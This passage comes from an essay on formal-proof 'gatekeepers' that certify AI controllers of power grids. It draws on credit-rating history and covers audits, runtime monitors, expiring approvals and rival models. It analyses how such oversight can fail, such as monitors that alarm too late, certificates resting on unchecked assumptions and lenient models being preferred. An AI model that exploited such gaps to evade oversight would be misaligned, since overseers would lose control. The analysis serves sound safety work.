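Banks kept using the copula for reasons to do with how they are organised. Traders needed a common language for prices, and the copula let them quote a price as a level of correlation. Risk controllers needed a standard way to check what traders told them. The most important reason was bonuses. A bank with an accepted model could calculate the profit on a deal that would last for years and record it immediately, and the trader's bonus depended on that profit. The title of one of the papers quotes a description of the copula as "a device for being able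 to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. A quant with a better private model would have struggled to get anyone else to accept its valuations.

The same thing could happen with grid models. Suppose two neighbouring companies agree each day how much reserve power to share, and the arrangement is worth 10 to each of them if both use the old model. It would be worth 12 to each if both used a better one, but only 4 if they used different models, because they would keep disagreeing about how much reserve there is. A company that switches alone loses 6. If q is the chance that its neighbour will switch too, switching pays on average only if

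12q + 4(1 − q) > 4q + 10(1 − q),

which means that q must be above about 43%. Both companies can know that the old model is worse and still keep it for years, and neither would be acting stupidly.

Market prices constantly test the copula, so its users learn about flaws sooner than users of a power grid model do. In 2005, after trouble at General Motors and Ford, the prices of different layers moved in ways that caused heavy losses for some users of these models, two years before the larger crisis. The banks had plenty of warning but kept using the formula. A grid company may get no such warning until a storm that its model leaves out. However, market prices are a less independent test than the weather, because the copula's popularity influenced those prices.

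The formula was only one part of the crisis, alongside reckless lending and heavy borrowing. The credit ratings that many investors relied on also had problems.

### Keeping out of trouble

Fear of blame is harder to document than convenience, because few people will tell an interviewer that they signed something to protect themselves, but the incentive is easy to understand. Suppose a grid operator suspects the gatekeeper's model is wrong. The chance of a blackout is 2% if she runs the approved plan and 1% if she overrides it and starts the backup generators. After a blackout, her managers would blame her 10% of the time if she had followed the gatekeeper and 90% if she had overridden it.

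Her chance of being blamed is then 0.2% if she follows the gatekeeper and 0.9% if she doesn't. Following it protects her career but doubles the risk to everyone else. This is true even if neither she nor her managers believe the certificate, as long as they all expect an inquiry to ask whether she followed the gatekeeper.

Independent approval can serve the same purpose for an organisation. With QinetiQ's signature, the ministry's team could show that it had consulted an outside expert. It is unclear whether anyone there thought of it that way, and Haddon-Cave's account of the "safe anyway" assumption suggests that most of the harm came from false belief. The protection didn't last, since he criticised ten people by name, some from each of the three organisations.

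A formal proof might protect people from blame better than a consultant's signature did. After a blackout, investigators could re-run the checker and confirm that the proof was valid, and the operator's lawyers could truthfully say that the mathematics was correct. An engineer who had written a memo about the 5% band would be in a worse position, because it would show that the company had known about the problem.

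The three causes can look identical from outside, since in each case the company goes on using the certificate. The differences show when the engineer sends everyone her memo with the records from December 2022 attached. Operators who had a false belief will ask for a wider band. Those who rely on the model because their neighbours do will agree with all of it and ask what the neighbours are planning. Those who rely on the model for protection from blame will ask who will sign for the change, and may ask her not to put such concerns in writing.

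## How could deference extend a gatekeeper's authority?

The grid company's certificate covers only the grid. If companies and officials defer to it for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, they could come to rely on the same gatekeeper elsewhere too. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. The gatekeeper does well in one domain, and people credit the method instead of the model of that domain.
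2. They accept its certificates in domains where the modelling is weaker.
3. Rules and contracts start to require a certificate.
4. Independent checks lapse, and people lose the skill to work without it.
5. The gatekeeper's errors become harder to see, and the gatekeeper becomes harder to remove.

Entrenchment is the process by which a gatekeeper becomes hard to question, replace or remove. A long sequence of steps can be unlikely even when each step seems to follow naturally from the last. If each step had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before, all five would happen about 17% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 59%. But some of the harm could come well before the fifth step.

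With no gatekeeper in operation, the evidence has to come from ARIA's plans and from older certifiers. Credit rating agencies are the fullest precedent.

### Does success on the grid count elsewhere?

Suppose the gatekeeper runs the grid for five years without an overload, and a health ministry considers using the gatekeeper for hospital triage, which decides the order in which doctors see patients. Ammann's 2026 list of possible applications includes both uses.

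The grid's record should make the ministry somewhat more confident, because the two gatekeepers would share a proof checker and much of their software. Suppose the ministry first put the chance of a serious flaw at 5% for these shared tools and 20% for the hospital model. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one serious flaw is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. Five good years on the grid might reduce the chance of a flaw in the tools to 1%. The chance of a serious flaw in the hospital's gatekeeper would then be 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or about 21%.

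An official who credits the whole success to "the method" would adjust much more. If the grid's model and tools each now have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the grid's gatekeeper has about a 2% chance of one. Applying that figure to the hospital would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

ARIA's original plan relied on success in one domain to persuade people about others. Dalrymple aimed for a demonstration "in at least one narrow domain", which he hoped would lead scientists to agree that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was a viable research direction. The programme's stated goal was to show that a gatekeeper could be "a viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many valuable uses of AI. The plan didn't make the official's mistake, because it called for a separate model of each domain and the consensus would have been about a line of research, but a minister who reads "universal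 solution" may well miss those distinctions.

The choice of first domain makes the mistake more tempting. Dalrymple wanted early applications to be ones that scientists already understood, could measure and could in principle predict, with existing methods for comparison. These criteria are sensible for a first project, but they mean that the gatekeeper's early record would come from the easiest cases and would tend to overstate how well the method works on harder ones.

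### The same certificate with a weaker model

A model for hospital triage would have to describe how ill patients are when they arrive, how fast they get worse and what tired nurses do when an alarm goes off. A proof based on that model could be as valid as one about the grid, and its certificate could look the same.

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann expects that developers may have to shift the target of verification "from correctness to consistency" for scientific models of subjects such as epidemics, ecology and the wider economy. The verdict would then mean something weaker, because a consistent model doesn't contradict itself but can still be wrong. For instance, every patient might recover overnight in a consistent model of influenza. Ammann acknowledges this difference and presents these models as aids to science, not as certified controllers. But someone who sees "verified" on both a grid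 controller and an epidemic model may not know that, for the epidemic model, it means only that the model is consistent.

Weak modelling can also enter through a link between domains. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to work together, and one of his examples was a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid. Including lockdowns makes the grid model more complete, but the grid's certificate then also depends on an epidemic model. If the original grid model has a 1% chance of a serious error and the epidemic model has a 10% chance, the combined model has about an 11% chance. The grid's operators could then be relying on an epidemic model that none of them has assessed.

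When ARIA changed course in November 2025, it said the tools would serve "a wider range of areas", including "more informal knowledge". In 2026 Ammann wrote that the deeper ambition was to make formal modelling and verification "more trusted, and applicable across a widening set of domains". The people building these tools therefore intend certificates to reach new fields, so the second step wouldn't have to happen by accident. Wanting a method to spread is normal for a research funder, and it doesn't show that anyone will accept bad models.

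### What nobody learns from a blocked plan

Feedback on a gatekeeper's decisions is one-sided. Everyone notices the blackout when it passes a bad plan, but when it blocks a good one, the backup runs instead and nobody sees that the plan would have worked. Lenders have the same problem, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

Suppose the grid's AI proposes one plan a day, and one plan every ten years is dangerous. A gatekeeper that blocks 100 plans a year at random would still have about a 93% chance of getting through a year without a blackout. It could also report that it had stopped 100 plans, while a perfect gatekeeper would have nothing to report in most years. A manager who counted each blocked plan as a blackout averted would prefer the random gatekeeper.

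The pressure to change the gatekeeper is one-sided. After a blackout, investigators ask why the gatekeeper approved the plan, and engineers make its model stricter, but no comparable event leads them to relax it. The gatekeeper may therefore become more cautious and more expensive over time, and each additional plan it blocks may add to its reputation for vigilance.

This hides needless caution more than it hides danger, because blackouts remain visible. But the company gathers data only on plans the gatekeeper allows, so no one finds out whether the world model is right about the forbidden ones.

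Blocked schedules are fairly easy to assess on an electricity grid. By the next day, engineers know the actual demand and which generators failed, and they can estimate whether a blocked schedule would have coped, because customers use about as much electricity whichever schedule the company runs. A hospital can't replay a day like this, because treatment changes the patient. If the gatekeeper blocks a plan to treat Mrs Jones before Mr Smith, staff can see from the records what happened when Mr Smith went first, but they largely have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Blocked plans are often hardest to assess in the domains that are hardest to model, so people lose a way to correct the gatekeeper where its model is more likely to be wrong.

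### How credit ratings became law

A credit rating is a grade, with AAA the highest, for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy traced how such private opinions gained legal force in the United States.

In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that banks could value bonds rated BBB or higher at their purchase price but had to write down the value of anything rated lower. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". Banks in doubt about a bond had to find support in at least two rating manuals. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test.

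Bankers protested that the ruling would give banks a false sense of security. Three months later the Comptroller told them that bank directors were still responsible for their own investments, and that he did not intend to delegate that responsibility to the rating agencies. Soon afterwards, a writer on bond ratings reported that dealers could almost never sell a bank a bond rated below BBB. The disclaimer seems to have had much less effect than the ruling.

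The first of these rules came soon after the crash of 1929, which had made ratings much less valuable as information. Regulators wanted a simple test of safety after the disaster, and ratings were available. The first step of the chain therefore isn't strictly necessary. Certificates for AI could likewise gain legal force after an accident, without a long record of success.

The larger expansion began in 1973, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, started to set brokers' capital requirements partly by the credit ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies. The SEC did not define the term. This omission favoured the agencies it already accepted and made it very hard for new ones to enter. Hundreds of rules, releases and regulations on securities, pensions, banking, property and insurance later used ratings.

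Partnoy calls the resulting power a "regulatory license". What a legal rule permits depends on the agency's rating, so borrowers will pay for a good one even if it gives investors no information. He compares the agency to a company that grades meat. While buyers are free to ignore the grades, the company has to be accurate or lose its customers. If the government then allows only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved grader, the company mainly has to stay approved, and it can start passing meat full of fat and filler. When regulators write a few agencies' ratings into the rules, Partnoy argues, "the markets become less vigilant about the agencies' work".

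Some financial institutions bought protection against defaults so that they could hold less capital under the rules. AIG, an American insurer, stated in 2007 that it had sold them $379 billion of this protection to provide "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation", according to the Office of Financial Research, a US government body.

Some scholars reject Partnoy's account because ratings did contain information. A study he cites found that about 10% of debt with Moody's top rating defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of debt rated just below investment grade. A certifier can also gain authority without regulatory backing. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers set up in 1901 to test appliances, had won consumers' trust this way by the early 1920s.

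### The top rating on mortgages

Rating agencies had built their reputation by rating the bonds of railroads and other companies. They then used the same grades for securities made from bundles of home loans, with which they had much less experience. They had little data on how high-risk mortgages performed, especially when house prices were flat or falling.

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Banks built many of these CDOs from the riskier layers of mortgage securities, which were hard to sell, and then divided each CDO into layers as well. The Commission found that CDOs transformed the mortgage market by creating a new source of demand for the lower-rated layers.

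The agencies had a financial reason to enter this market. The three largest doubled their combined yearly revenue to more than $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, and most of the increase came from complex products, according to the chairman of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. He said the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis, "and they did it for the money".

According to the subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the two largest agencies began to downgrade these securities in July 2007 and eventually cut the vast majority of the AAA ratings to junk. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The subcommittee also reported that the mass downgrades set off sales of assets that had lost their investment grade.

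That last effect matters for the fifth step because correcting a verdict can do great damage once many institutions depend on it. If twenty regions used one grid model and a regulator discovered that it left out cold fronts, withdrawing the certificates would push all twenty onto expensive backups at once. The regulator might understandably wait for more evidence.

Nobody can pay a sound proof checker to accept an invalid proof, which is a major difference from a rating agency. But people write the formal models that the proofs depend on, and AI companies may pay them to do so.

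### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the crisis, Congress tried to reverse the third step. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their regulations. The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) describes three replacements, each with its own difficulties: written definitions of creditworthiness, models set by regulators, and outside firms other than rating agencies. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) points to the lack of a valid, universally accepted alternative.

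Regulators had rewritten most of the relevant federal rules by 2016, but the SEC did not remove ratings from one set of trading rules until June 2023, thirteen years after the Act. Lizarraga (2023), an SEC commissioner, explained that the new standard relied on credit risk models instead of ratings.

*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) found that many references to ratings were still in force. Federal laws on financing highways and water projects still required investment-grade ratings, and in 2016 the communications regulator adopted a new rule that used ratings. The Act didn't cover state law or international banking rules. Congress had also tried to make the agencies easier to sue, but according to Partnoy the SEC undid the change.

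Investors didn't give up ratings either. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* examined the written investment rules of bond funds and found that 94% of American funds and 65% of European ones used ratings by 2020. Since 2010, the share of funds that didn't use them had fallen by almost half in both regions. Moody's shares rose about 355% between the signing of the Act and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose about 112%.

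Partnoy explains this as "stickiness": once people have organised their work around a measure, stopping is difficult and costly. This explains a slow decline in reliance well, but is less convincing when reliance rises, as it did among bond funds. The study of funds points to a lack of practical alternatives and to investors' need for a simple limit on what their fund manager may buy. Mollengarden, writing in a Yale law journal, sees a mismatch in the Act itself, because Congress thought investors relied too much on ratings but ordered the removal of references to ratings from rules. The legal requirement probably helped ratings become a common language, and people had other reasons to keep using them.

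The reforms may even have made ratings worse. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers think the agencies had become more protective of their reputations. A gatekeeper's engineers would have a similar incentive after a blackout. One-sided feedback would make their false warnings even harder to detect than those about bonds, because investors can at least see whether a company with a poor rating repays its debts.

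Banks are the best example of reduced reliance on credit ratings. Their regulators told them to judge for themselves whether a borrower could repay, and explained how. A bank may still look at ratings, but it has to consider and document other evidence and make the final decision itself. Removing a requirement seems to work better when people also get help doing without it.

### Who still knows how to do the work?

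The regulator of American credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, gave similar advice in 2013. It warned that many corporate credit unions, which serve other credit unions, had relied too heavily on ratings without doing their own analysis. This is the fourth step of the chain, though the warning doesn't show whether these institutions had lost the skill or never had much of it.

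With a gatekeeper, the loss could follow from the purpose of the system. ARIA says on its programme page that success would allow people to use AI safely "in domains that currently require human-in-the-loop oversight". Much of the economic benefit comes from freeing people from this work. But suppose that on three days a year, probably including the day of the worst storm, neither the AI nor the backup can be trusted, and the grid company still has to draw up a schedule by hand. If twenty dispatchers take turns, each will do it about once every seven years.

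Training can slow this decline, and Ammann's plan funds tools to help people audit models and follow what AI agents are doing. But auditing a model is a different skill from running a grid without one. An organisation that could still audit its gatekeeper but could no longer run the grid itself might recognise that the gatekeeper was wrong and have no safe way to switch it off.

### Do laws on AI give certificates legal force?

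Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act creates a "presumption of conformity", which resembles a regulatory licence. If a high-risk AI system follows an approved European technical standard, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. An AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity counts as high-risk, so the grid's controller would probably qualify. Its supplier would normally assess it without an outside body.

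The Act requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the developer has fixed in advance, but it doesn't require a formal proof. The committees that write the standards could still decide to accept a proof as evidence, which would give a certificate legal weight without a new vote in any parliament. The Act limits this weight more than the American rules limited the weight of ratings, because national authorities can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act if they find it dangerous.

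California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a more direct reward. Private organisations approved by the state would certify AI developers, and certification would help protect a developer in lawsuits over injury or damage. The bill and later proposals like it concern private oversight in general and don't depend on formal proofs. The incentive is the one Partnoy described. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost $10 million and a certificate would halve that, the certificate is worth up to $5 million to the developer even if it makes the product no safer. Supporters can reply that the prospect of protection would bring in companies that might otherwise have no outside scrutiny, which is a benefit if the certifiers are strict.

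Some American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, which commits them to inspection but not to formal proof. These agreements could create a group of auditors whose opinions matter to the government, which is how rating agencies became important, but they don't by themselves give the auditors the power to permit anything.

None of these measures gives a gatekeeper's proof legal force today, but later rules could add such a proof to them. ARIA has hoped for something similar. Its October 2024 call for research on governing gatekeepers, its fullest statement on the subject, describes the programme's tools as the platform for "a global assurance mechanism" that different parties would use to verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. Ammann's 2026 thesis gives a smaller example, in which a regulator accepts a company's safety case because the proof behind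 it can be transferred between organisations.

### Why the chain might break

Deference to gatekeepers might never develop if there is too little demand for them. In his plan, Dalrymple took seriously the objection that nobody would use verified systems because the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead. He argued that even a very safe system achieves nothing if people won't accept it in place of riskier ones. A gatekeeper that blocks many useful plans is expensive, so companies have good reason to avoid it. For now, too little use of gatekeepers is a more likely problem than too much deference to them.

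The political route is also harder now, because a global mechanism needs countries to agree on norms and Ammann now thinks they are less likely to do so in time. The criteria that could make an early record look too good also discourage careless expansion, as long as people keep applying them. For example, a funder that insists on solid science and predictable behaviour would reject a gatekeeper for most social policy.

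ARIA has also considered this danger. Its 2024 call offered £3.4 million for researchers in economics, law and the social sciences to study questions such as who should set acceptable levels of risk. One of the leading concerns Ammann lists is whether institutions can absorb the technology without losing the ways people now hold them to account. Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem, but the rating agencies' authority grew for decades with much less of it.

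The most distinctive protection is that anyone with the certificate, the model and a computer can recheck the proof. Someone who doubts a derivation can run a second checker, whereas an investor who doubted a AAA rating in 2006 had to do a separate analysis and then persuade others to believe it over Moody's. No agency could charge high prices for checks that people can run themselves, so a monopoly on checking would be very hard to maintain.

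### Who controls the model?

Open checking weakens the authority of whoever runs the checker. It does much less to the authority of whoever writes the model.

Suppose a regulator accepts three models of the grid. The first requires a 6% reserve to keep the chance of an overload under one in a million, the second 8% and the third 11%. The proofs are public, and every checker in the country accepts them. A company that pays for its own reserve will be strongly tempted to choose the first model. Banks that sold mortgage securities had similar reasons to prefer the rating agency with the most generous method.

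The regulator could prevent this by approving only one model. Whoever writes that model would then decide how much reserve every company buys and which dangers count, and any mistake in the model would affect every company. Rechecking the certificate would not help in either case, because the disagreement is entirely about the model.

The SEC's trading rules show how easily authority can pass from one gatekeeper to another. After the SEC removed credit ratings from the rules, it needed another standard of creditworthiness and chose one based on models. The rating agencies lost a role, but the people affected by the rules still depend on someone to judge which model is good enough.

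Publishing the model does spread some authority. A meteorologist in another country could read it and point out that it treats cold weather and generator failures as unrelated. ARIA requires its governance research to be open to all and funds its tools as open-source work by default, which makes this kind of criticism easier. Ammann also wants the system to record where each change came from. But if the meteorologist can't change the model and can only file a complaint with the company that maintains it, that company still has the authority, and the few specialists able to judge the complaint may work there.

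When a proof is open to checking, nearly everyone shares authority over whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Outsiders share authority over the model behind the proof only if they can get a bad assumption corrected, or can use a different model without losing their legal permission to operate.

### Signs to watch for

Each step would leave evidence that people could look for.

| Step | Evidence for the chain | Evidence against it |
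|---|---|---|
| Credit goes to the method | A hospital buys a gatekeeper because of its record on the grid | Buyers ask for tests of the hospital model first |
| Weaker models gain acceptance | New certificates use the same label with less data behind them | A certifier refuses a field because nobody can model it well |
| Rules require certificates | A law, insurer or contract treats a certificate as sufficient | Rules treat it as one piece of evidence and make it expire |
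| Checks and skills decline | Companies cut manual drills and their own forecasting | Staff regularly run the system without the gatekeeper |
| Removal becomes hard | Certificates stay in force long after someone shows the model is wrong | A regulator suspends a gatekeeper and the service continues |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A company might cut its forecasting staff because an outside forecast is better, and a hospital might cite the grid's record alongside excellent tests of its own. Insurers' contracts may be the best place to look early, since an insurer can demand a certificate without waiting for legislation. A discount for certified systems would be weak evidence of deference unless the insurer also dismissed the engineers it employed to examine the model.

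The third step could take a long time. Moody's issued its first ratings 22 years before the first formal federal rule that relied on ratings, and the SEC's rule came 42 years after that one. If a decade passed without a law requiring a gatekeeper's certificate, that would be only weak evidence that no such law was coming.

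## What would keep trust in line with the proof?

The cheapest remedy is to print the conditions of a guarantee next to the verdict. Instead of "safe to run", the grid operator's screen could show this:

> We have proved that the chance of an overload tomorrow is at most one in a million if demand stays within 5% of forecast and cold weather doesn't make power stations fail. Both assumptions failed at other companies in December 2022. We haven't examined who loses power if the controller cuts customers off. Our engineers estimate a 1% chance that the model is inadequate this winter.

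This addresses mistakes about scope, such as when people saw a green icon beside one feature and thought the whole password manager was verified. It can't reveal an assumption its writers don't know they made. The wording also needs testing, since Kaufman and Murali found that vague comments made programmers less accurate and more confident. The company could test it by describing ten imaginary evenings to its operators and asking which ones the guarantee covers. Operators who think it promises power to the hospital have misread it.

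### Is a warning enough?

Experiments on other kinds of advice suggest that a warning helps a little. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Most certificates are written impersonally, and impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

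Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from people who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that has disclosed the 5% assumption might feel free to stop worrying about it.

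A caveat that is the same every evening also gives the operator no reason to worry about one evening more than another. A warning such as "A cold front is due, and forecasts were off by more than 5% in two of the last six cold fronts" would be much more useful.

Making people think before they see the verdict may work better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*, such as having people make their own decision before an AI showed its recommendation. Participants who had to think first followed wrong advice less often than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On the grid, the operator could write down which assumption is most likely to fail tonight before the screen shows whether the plan has passed, though she would probably find this annoying.

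### Auditing what the proof takes for granted

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates research on defining a system's purpose from research on assessing whether the system works as specified. A grid company could similarly have one team check proofs and another, which doesn't report to the developers, audit the world model and the specification.

The auditors will need tools. Ammann wants software that shows people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and records where choices came from. ARIA's February 2025 call for this work also proposed letting people inspect examples of what a system might do under a proven guarantee, to see whether the behaviour makes sense.

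Ordinary counterexamples appear only when a proof fails, so they don't reveal the dangerous omissions that let a proof succeed. To find those, an auditor would have to search for harmful plans that the specification allows. She could use the tool to find the plan that meets the specification but leaves the most people without power, which might be one that cuts off a whole district before the evening peak.

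She could also remove assumptions one at a time. In the earlier example of the two transmission lines, dropping the assumption that they fail independently makes the worst-case risk a thousand times higher. She would then know how heavily the certificate depends on that assumption and could check what storms do to the lines.

Such tools can search only what the model contains. If the model represents the district only as 40 megawatts of demand, someone who knows the city has to notice that the hospital is there. If the model leaves out temperature, the tools can't find a scenario involving a cold front.

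The evidence that machine-assisted audits find real faults comes mainly from software. In Philipp's project, AI agents looking for counterexamples found serious defects in specifications, and auditors of Claude's repairs found faults that the tests had missed. ARIA offered a combined £14.2 million for the interfaces and the software behind them, but planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme. Such reviews are a poor measure of whether an audit works. English translations made Siu and colleagues' participants more comfortable without making them significantly more accurate, and Buçinca's participants disliked what helped them. It would be better to plant omissions in world models and count how many the auditors find.

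### Checking a system nobody may see

Companies may refuse to show outsiders the system at all. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying zero-knowledge proofs to formal verification. The company first publishes a commitment to the system, which keeps the system hidden but prevents the company from later swapping it for another. The specification and the certificate are public. The company then proves that the certificate is valid for the committed system without revealing the system.

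This would help a regulator who suspects that a certificate refers to last year's controller, although somebody would still have to confirm that the system now running is the one the proof covers. The method is at an early stage. Within two hours, one version handled systems with about 4,000 possible states and another handled about two million. Even two million is small, since 21 on-off switches have about that many combinations. The public certificate might also reveal the secret system, a problem Berrang and colleagues leave open.

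*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles neural networks of a more practical size. It produced proofs about secret networks with 2.9 million adjustable numbers in five minutes, and an outsider could check one in ten seconds. The proofs guarantee only that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. A hospital could show that a small typing error won't alter a patient's predicted risk, but the prediction might still be wrong.

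Secrecy can also defeat an audit. If the model of demand is secret as well as the controller, outsiders can confirm that the proof is valid but can't notice that the model leaves out cold fronts. Keeping only the controller secret is much less harmful.

### Monitors that act early enough

A runtime monitor can detect when an assumption stops being true while the system runs, but it has to do so early enough to leave time for a response. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded at 5% and the reserve ran out ten minutes later, but the backup generator needed thirty minutes.

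Faster detection would hardly help, because a cold generator still takes half an hour to start. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* suggests that AI could respond to grid irregularities in milliseconds, which is valuable if the response is to open a switch.

The alternative is to sound the alarm earlier. If r is the reserve, v the fastest rate at which demand can pull away from the forecast, and T the time the backup needs, the alarm must sound when the gap is no larger than

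r − v · T = 6% − (0.1% per minute × 30 minutes) = 3%.

This is the idea behind the simplex architecture, a standard design in control engineering that ARIA's plans include. The advanced controller is allowed to run only while the backup could still rescue the system. Ammann envisages certifying the controller, monitor and backup together, so the proof would also have to cover the handover.

Earlier alarms are more often false. Suppose the day's largest forecast error follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5%. An alarm set at 5% would sound about once in six years, and one set at 3% about eight times a year. Each handover costs money, and after forty needless ones, operators may look for a way to turn the alarm off. The value of v is also an assumption. If a storm makes demand rise twice as fast, the formula gives a threshold of zero, and the backup would have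 to start before anything had gone wrong.

A backup can fail for the same reason as the main system. If cold has frozen the gas supply, the backup generators won't start, even if the alarm switches to them on time.

A monitor also can't detect a harm that nobody specified. When the controller cuts off the hospital's district, demand falls slightly, the lines carry less power, and every reading stays within its limits. The operators will probably first learn of the outage when the hospital calls them.

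### Approvals that run out

Some changes are too slow for a monitor to catch in time. Heat pumps might take ten years to push winter demand outside the band the proof assumes, and the alarm may then come too late to act on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again.

The approval of the world model needs an expiry date, like the grid's certificate, which already expires every night. Suppose the model has a 2% chance each year of becoming outdated, and reviewers always notice at the next review. The grid would then run on an outdated model about 1% of the time with yearly reviews, and about 5% of the time with a review every five years. If reviewers missed half the faults at each review, which is roughly the rate at which programmers missed bad assertions, the figure for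 yearly reviews would rise to about 3%.

Frequent reviews help even when reviewers are mediocre, as long as they look at new evidence. Re-running the checker on the same model would renew the approval without testing anything new. Renewal should require the latest forecasts and demand figures, a list of changes to the grid, and the dates when the monitor sounded.

One advantage of an expiry date over a power to withdraw approval is that the company has to act, whereas a regulator may keep putting off a withdrawal, especially if the certificate also gives the company legal protection. But if twenty regions' approvals expire on the same day and the reviewers aren't ready, the regulator will almost certainly grant an extension, so the dates should be staggered. The company also has to be able to run the backup for weeks, or everyone will know that the deadline won't be enforced.

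### Do rival models help?

A second team could build its own model of the grid, and the gatekeeper could allow a plan only if it passes under both models. The second team might include something the first forgot, and omissions are the hardest faults for an auditor to see.

Suppose each team has a 1% chance of leaving out something important. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail to protect the grid 0.01% of the time. But separate teams tend to share mistakes, as they did in the software experiments Rushby described. If the second team has a 30% chance of sharing any omission the first makes, both will fail 0.3% of the time. The second model then reduces the risk by a factor of about three instead of a hundred. Different sources of information probably matter more than different employers, so one team might work from demand records and the other from the physics of heating buildings.

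Disagreements between the models would be useful in themselves. If one team's bound is a hundred times higher than the other's on cold evenings, the engineers can examine how each model treats those evenings before a blackout happens.

Whether any of this improves safety depends on the rule for combining the models. Letting companies choose among approved models favours the least cautious one. If every plan must pass all the models, the most cautious team determines everybody's costs, and a badly built model could block good plans for years. A regulator could let the company challenge the strictest model with evidence, which would at least focus the argument on the assumptions, as it should be.

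### Who decides what counts as safe?

Experts can investigate whether demand will stay within 5% of forecast. Whether one overload in a million days is acceptable, and who should lose power first, are questions for the people affected. ARIA funds six projects on the links between its technology and society. Aviv Ovadya's team works on public deliberation over specifications, and Markus Brill's on ways to combine people's preferences about safety. The others cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and verification that protects secrets, which Berrang and Giacobbe help to lead. (The governance project began at the Centre for Future Generations, whose advanced AI programme has since moved to a new organisation called Arq, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*.)

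*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brill's project, studies how to decide which options society consents to when each person reports how they rank the options and which ones they find acceptable. One use it mentions is deciding which actions an automated power grid may take without human approval.

Majority approval is the obvious rule, but it lets most people impose a serious harm on a few. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues favour, an option needs at least half the voters to accept it, and a group can block it if no member finds it acceptable and

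(size of group) / (number who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options every member prefers to it).

Suppose 100 residents consider ten plans for dealing with a shortage. Eighty accept a plan that always cuts off the same district. The twenty who live there reject it and rank it last. The left side is 20/80, or 0.25, which exceeds the right side, 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, so they can block the plan. If they all preferred only seven of the other nine plans to it, the right side would be 0.3 and the plan would survive. A minority's power to block therefore grows with its size and with how low its members rank the option.

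Dong and colleagues tested several rules on existing data. In 37 of 60 cases from survey data about who should receive kidneys, majority approval let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. In all 60, a rule that protected only minorities let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted. The combined rule avoids both faults by design, so the experiments show how often the simpler rules go wrong, but not that residents would accept the outcome. The analysis also assumes that people vote truthfully, whereas the twenty residents could rank a merely inconvenient plan last to block it.

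ARIA's 2024 call raised another gap in the grid's specification, which counts overloads but not their severity. Nuclear regulators use risk curves, which show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. One grid might have a blackout every ten years that kills one person, and another might have a blackout every thousand years that kills a hundred. Both average one death per decade, but the public may well think the second is worse. A risk curve lets the specification reflect that.

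The law could fill some of the remaining gaps in the specification. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. If cutting off a hospital is illegal, such an agent would refuse to do it even if the specification didn't mention hospitals. But proving that it will always refuse would require translating the law into mathematics, which is difficult because statutes often use imprecise words like "reasonable".

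*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the wider aim of aligning AI and institutions together using "thick models of value". Existing institutions may struggle even with the more modest plans. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation.

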